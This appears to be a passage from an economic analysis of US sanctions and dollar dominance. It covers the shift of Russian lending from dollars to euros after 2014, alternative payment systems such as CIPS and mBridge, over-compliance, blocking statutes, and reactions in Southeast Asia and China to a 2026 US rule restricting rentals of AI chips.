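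The United States has other sources of power besides the dollar. A German bank that lends in euros avoids New York's banking system, but the German government can still restrict the bank if the two governments agree. Data centre operators also comply with American rules because they want American chips.

The more likely people think they are to become targets of sanctions, the more sanctions probably frighten them. A Chilean company buying servers from Texas has little reason to worry, but a Russian company in 2014 had good reason to. The dollar could therefore lose ground in some countries but stay dominant overall. Its share of payments over Swift rose to 51.3 percent in October 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Доля евро в расчетах через SWIFT в октябре достигла исторического минимума* (2026). The euro's share fell to a record low of 20.82 percent, and the yuan's was 2.95 percent. At the end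 of 2025, central banks held 56.77 percent of their foreign reserves in dollars and 1.95 percent in yuan, according to IMF figures in MGR Online's *ผลสำรวจชี้ บริษัทต่างชาติกว่า 95% เตรียมคงระดับ-เพิ่มการใช้เงินหยวนทำธุรกรรม* (2026).

Switching away from the dollar is hard because a currency is useful only if other people accept it. China limits the movement of money across its border. It also sells more abroad than it buys, so foreigners earn few yuan to use among themselves (Világgazdaság, *Itt az idő*, 2025). The euro is easier to obtain, but the governments behind it are often American allies.

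Even a lasting loss of power might be worth accepting, since a government gains nothing from a power it never uses. The loss has also not been obvious so far. The huge fine on BNP Paribas in 2014 showed every bank the risk of using the dollar, yet European companies still left Iran in 2018 when Washington threatened their access to it.

### Lending to Russia after 2014

Russia from 2014 to 2021 is a good test of whether borrowers who are not under sanctions move away from the dollar. The American and European lending limits of 2014 covered only a short list of large Russian companies. Others could still borrow, and the sanctions did not favour any currency. Even so, the dollar's share of foreign banks' claims on Russia, which are mostly loans, fell from about 65 percent to 25 percent, while the euro's rose from 20 percent to 45 percent.

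*Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit* (Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry, 2025) attributes the shift to the risk that a dollar repayment would not go through. If a Chinese bank lends $100 million for five years to an unsanctioned Russian steelmaker, every payment of interest and principal has to pass through a bank in New York, which the US Treasury can fine even for an innocent mistake. That bank might refuse a payment in the fourth year even though the steelmaker has the money. A euro loan does not carry this risk, because the EU does not claim authority over foreigners merely for using its currency.

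Borrowers and lenders had noticed the risk that dollar payments could be blocked. By early 2015, lawyers in London were adding clauses to Russian loans that let the borrower repay a dollar debt in another currency. A dollar bond that the Russian government issued in 2016 allowed repayment in euros, pounds or Swiss francs if dollar payments became impossible.

To check whether companies under sanctions were using euros to get around the rules, the researchers first compared the debts of large Russian companies with those of companies in similar emerging markets. Dollar debt fell by about 45 percent among Russian companies, whether or not they were under sanctions. Euro debt roughly doubled, but only among companies not under sanctions, so evasion does not explain the shift to euros. The sample included only 15 to 17 Russian companies not under sanctions, each of which owed at least $1 billion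 in dollars in 2013.

The main evidence comes from confidential Bank of England records of lending abroad by 285 banks in Britain. Many have foreign parents, which makes it possible to compare banks from countries that had imposed sanctions with those from countries that had not, such as China. Banks from the sanctioning countries cut their lending to Russia by about half relative to the others. That estimate is imprecise, and a stricter comparison that also uses the banks' lending to other countries gives a cut of about a third.

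Banks from sanctioning countries and banks from other countries both moved away from the dollar in their lending to Russia. Euro loans grew about 3.5 times relative to dollar loans at banks from sanctioning countries and about 7.5 times at the others, though the difference could be chance. A Chinese bank had no sanctions from its own government to obey, but its dollar payments still went through New York.

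For large loans made jointly by several banks, the cost of borrowing in dollars rather than euros rose by about 0.54 percentage points more for Russian borrowers than for other emerging-market borrowers. On a $300 million loan, that is about $1.6 million a year. Euro lending rose by about 94 percent relative to dollar lending.

The Russian government was also encouraging companies to use fewer dollars, which could explain part of the shift. But euro loans became cheaper, whereas greater demand from borrowers alone should have made them more expensive. The shift also appeared in Brazil, India, China and South Africa, where Moscow's policy did not apply. Banks from sanctioning countries that had been lending to Russia in 2013 moved towards euros there by about 120 percent more than other banks did, and they did not clearly lend less. The pattern was absent in the countries whose votes at the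 United Nations differed most from America's, which weakens the evidence from outside Russia.

### How much oversight the United States lost

Garofalo and colleagues count a loan as under American or allied control if it is in dollars or if the lender's parent is in a sanctioning country. By that measure, the United States and its allies controlled about 95 percent of foreign bank claims on Russia at the end of 2013, 74 percent at the end of 2021 and 61 percent in 2024.

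The coalition may have lost more power than the fall in its share of credit suggests. In a standard economic model, a borrower uses several sources of credit that are imperfect substitutes for one another. If sources with a combined share *s* withdraw, the logarithm of the cost of credit rises by −ln(1 − *s*) ÷ (σ − 1), where σ measures how easily one source replaces another. The numerator is about 3.0 when *s* is 0.95 and about 1.35 when *s* is 0.74. The potential damage, measured by this rise, therefore falls by 55 percent, although the controlled share fell by only about a fifth. The damage falls this much because the share of credit outside the coalition's control grew from 5 to 26 percent.

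But the figures also show that allied governments gained the power Washington lost. Before 2014 most of the coalition's control came from the dollar, largely through dollar loans by non-American banks. Much of the new euro lending came from European and Japanese banks, whose governments could still restrict it and did so after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Washington lost some of its ability to act alone, which matters most when allies disagree, as they did over Iran.

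The sanctions reduced Russia's foreign credit as well as weakening American control over what remained. Lending to Russia by banks in Britain fell from about £25 billion to £7 billion, and the total debt of large Russian companies not under sanctions fell by nearly as much as that of sanctioned companies.

### What the alternative payment systems carry

China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) settles payments in yuan, as CHIPS does in dollars. It handled 182.8 trillion yuan (about $27.4 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Báo Mới's *Giao dịch nhân dân tệ qua hệ thống thanh toán xuyên biên giới* (2026). That is about $130 billion per working day.

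About 80 percent of CIPS payments rely on Swift messages, according to S&P Global figures that Világgazdaság cites. Banks that take part indirectly must use Swift to send instructions to a direct participant, so a sanctioned bank that has lost access to Swift cannot join this way. China has therefore been adding direct participants, which numbered 210 in June 2026, according to HK01's *人民幣跨境支付系統再擴張 覆蓋全球192個國家及地區* (2026).

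Sanctions probably explain only part of the growth in CIPS payments. These rose by 63 percent in March 2026 after war broke out in Iran, but the French bank Natixis noted that yuan payments were also rising over Swift, which sanctioned banks cannot use. It thought the main cause was that Chinese companies were using yuan for more of their own foreign business. Before that, annual growth had slowed from 43 percent in 2024 to 3 percent in 2025. Ding Shuang, an economist at Standard Chartered quoted by Báo Mới, thinks the number of members may matter more than the yearly total, because the system's value is that payments can move to it when necessary.

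Russia's central bank began building its own messaging system after Western governments threatened in 2014 to cut the country off from Swift. It works well inside Russia, but in early 2024 only about 160 foreign institutions had joined. The EU has since barred EU banks outside Russia from connecting, and the US Treasury has warned that joining is a sign of possible sanctions evasion. There is no reliable public figure for the value of the foreign payments the system carries.

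Central banks are also testing links between digital versions of their currencies. A Thai bank can use the mBridge platform to pay an Emirati bank directly in central-bank money, without a correspondent account or Swift message. The platform had processed about $55.5 billion in just over 4,000 payments by January 2026, according to The Business Times' *China-led cross-border digital currency platform sees surge in transactions*. The digital yuan made up about 95 percent of the value. The Bank for International Settlements, which had overseen the project, left it in late 2024.

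France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX in January 2019 to preserve trade with Iran, but it failed despite their support. Under the scheme, European importers of Iranian goods would pay European exporters to Iran. This required Iranian sales to Europe, which had collapsed when Europeans stopped buying Iran's oil. INSTEX also covered only goods such as food and medicine, which American sanctions already exempted. It completed one transaction, for medical supplies in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023.

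| System | What it does | Amount carried |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS | Settles dollar payments | About $2 trillion per business day in 2025 |
| CIPS | Settles yuan payments | About $130 billion per working day in 2026 |
| Russia's messaging system | Sends payment instructions | No reliable figure for foreign payments |
| mBridge | Exchanges central-bank digital currencies | About $55.5 billion in total by January 2026 |
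| INSTEX | Cancelled European and Iranian debts against each other | One transaction before it closed |

A particular buyer could escape sanctions by using alternatives to the dollar, even if these are small and costly, as defenders of sanctions often argue. Their size and cost are better reasons to doubt that the dollar will lose its dominant position. China sold Russia about $115 billion of goods in all of 2024, less than CIPS now handles in a day. A data centre willing to accept yuan could likewise receive the $7 billion for a lease like Tencent's without noticeably changing the totals.

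### Lawful customers who lose service

Some of the cost comes from over-compliance, or refusing business that the rules allow. Examples include the fall in lending to Russian companies outside the 2014 sanctions and the disruption of trade finance. The economists Matthieu Crozet and Julian Hinz found that most of the exports to Russia that Western countries lost after 2014 were goods that neither side had banned. Using French customs records, they ruled out consumer boycotts as the cause and found that disrupted trade finance played an important part. French exporters therefore lost legal sales because their banks were cautious.

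There is much less evidence for cloud services, and it consists of single cases. In July 2025, days after the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft cut off the company's email and other online services. EU sanctions do not apply to an Indian company's business in India, but they do bind Microsoft's European subsidiaries. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after the cutoff.

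The International Criminal Court decided that same year to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. The United States had sanctioned the court's prosecutor, who lost access to his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. With under 2,000 staff, the court is a minor customer, but it was leaving because of what might happen next, as Lew's argument predicts.

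Chip sellers' refusal to supply data centres with any Chinese tenants, even those below the licence threshold, is a much larger case. In *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Okun and Viterale report that Greg Poling of CSIS summed up Washington's message to companies that want American chips as "you can't have Chinese customers, period". A Chinese-owned hospital company that needs 16 chips to read scans may lose access to them, as may the developers that the rule targets. Nobody has yet counted such refusals.

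A government that wants to deny computing power to as many Chinese users as possible may welcome some of these effects, but they are harder to justify if it wants foreign companies to keep using American technology, which is also a stated aim of US policy.

### Blocking statutes

The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996, in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with certain foreign laws and allows them to sue for the damage those laws cause. It also bars courts in the EU from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws.

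Deutsche Telekom's dispute with Bank Melli shows how hard it is to apply the EU law that forbids companies to comply with certain American sanctions. In 2018 the German company cancelled the phone and internet contracts of the Iranian bank's German branch. Telekom earned about half its revenue in the United States, and the branch was a tiny customer. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that if the evidence suggested Telekom had been complying with American sanctions, it would have to prove that it had another reason for cancelling. But the court also told German judges to consider how much Telekom stood to lose if it kept the contracts. A company with a large American business can therefore argue that obeying the European law would cost it too much.

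Hilgenstock also cites Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany that the German government supported. Allseas, a Swiss-based company that was laying the pipe, abruptly left the project in December 2019 after the US Congress threatened sanctions against companies that supplied ships for it. Russia finished the pipeline nearly two years later with its own vessels. Allies have resented such restrictions, but their companies have seldom defied them.

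### How Southeast Asia reacted to the 2026 rule

Much of the immediate cost of the November rule fell on countries that did not impose it. Shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies that build data-centre infrastructure, fell almost 20 percent the day after the announcement, according to The Standard's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data center boom, shares slump* (2026). Malaysia has approved about $95 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expected new projects with Chinese links to take months longer. "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits," he told CNA in *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*.

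The governments mostly cooperated. Malaysia had required permits for shipments of American AI chips since July 2025, and its trade minister told data centres to comply with the new rule. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials with checks, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Wong also said that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never arrive there. In 2025 the country accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue but used only about 1 percent of its chips.

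These countries have few other places to buy advanced chips in quantity, so their cooperation is not evidence that they approve of the rule. The rule also exempts American cloud companies, which puts local competitors at a disadvantage. A government that pays for its own data centres might reasonably conclude that it should not depend on a single country's chips.

### China's countermeasures

China has a better means of retaliation because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and many electronic devices. Its April 2025 export controls caused shortages among American carmakers within weeks, according to NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit* (2026). That October it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licences for some trade outside China in products containing its rare earths.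 Swanson and Tobin (2025), in *China's rare-earth restrictions aim to beat US at its own game*, trace the idea to a 2020 American rule that restricted foreign-made products destined for Huawei.

The retaliation worked. When the two countries agreed a truce at the end of October 2025, China suspended the new controls for a year and Washington suspended an expansion of its own. The American measure would have extended the restrictions on a listed company to any firm in which it owned at least half, making it harder for listed companies to buy through subsidiaries, a recurring weakness of both payment and export controls. This is the clearest case of a restriction's cost changing American policy, and the pressure came from a shortage of goods, not the dollar.

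In April 2026 China also authorised action against foreigners who enforce what it calls unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction, which can include secondary sanctions. Officials may refuse them entry, expel them or seize their assets. A Singapore data centre that drops a Chinese customer to satisfy Washington could now face a penalty in China, which matters if it also does business there. Like the EU's statute, the Chinese rules force companies to choose between American and local law, but Beijing can impose heavier penalties on those that follow American law.

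On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American rule. China's suspension of its rare-earth controls ends on 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*, so China could retaliate by letting the suspension expire.

### Will lost customers buy Chinese chips?

Industry analysts warn that customers who cannot rent American chips will fund the development of Chinese ones. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint called the loss of remote access a severe short-term bottleneck for Chinese companies but a "massive long-term catalyst for decoupling". After the announcement, shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose 7 percent, while Alibaba's fell 5 percent. Investors evidently expected the restrictions to help Chinese chipmakers and hurt their customers.

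The companies that own the rented chips could also lose revenue. ChinaTalk estimates that large rented clusters contain 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which would bring in about $25 billion a year if each rented at the August price of $2.35 an hour. That is an upper limit on the lost rent, since large customers pay less and many of the chips could be rented to others. The loss would be much larger if Chinese developers moved their software to Huawei's chips permanently.

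But Beijing was promoting its own chips before the rule. In November 2025 it told new data centres that had received state money to use only Chinese AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026), so American companies would not have kept that part of the market by continuing to sell. Chinese companies were willing to pay large deposits for foreign computing, which suggests that domestic chips were too scarce or too poor to replace it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected rented foreign data centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

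How much the restriction costs the United States depends on how quickly Chinese factories can replace the computing that Chinese developers can no longer rent. If this takes five years, American companies lose some rental income, but Chinese developers are short of computing in the meantime. The United States will have given up those customers for only a brief delay if the factories catch up within a year.
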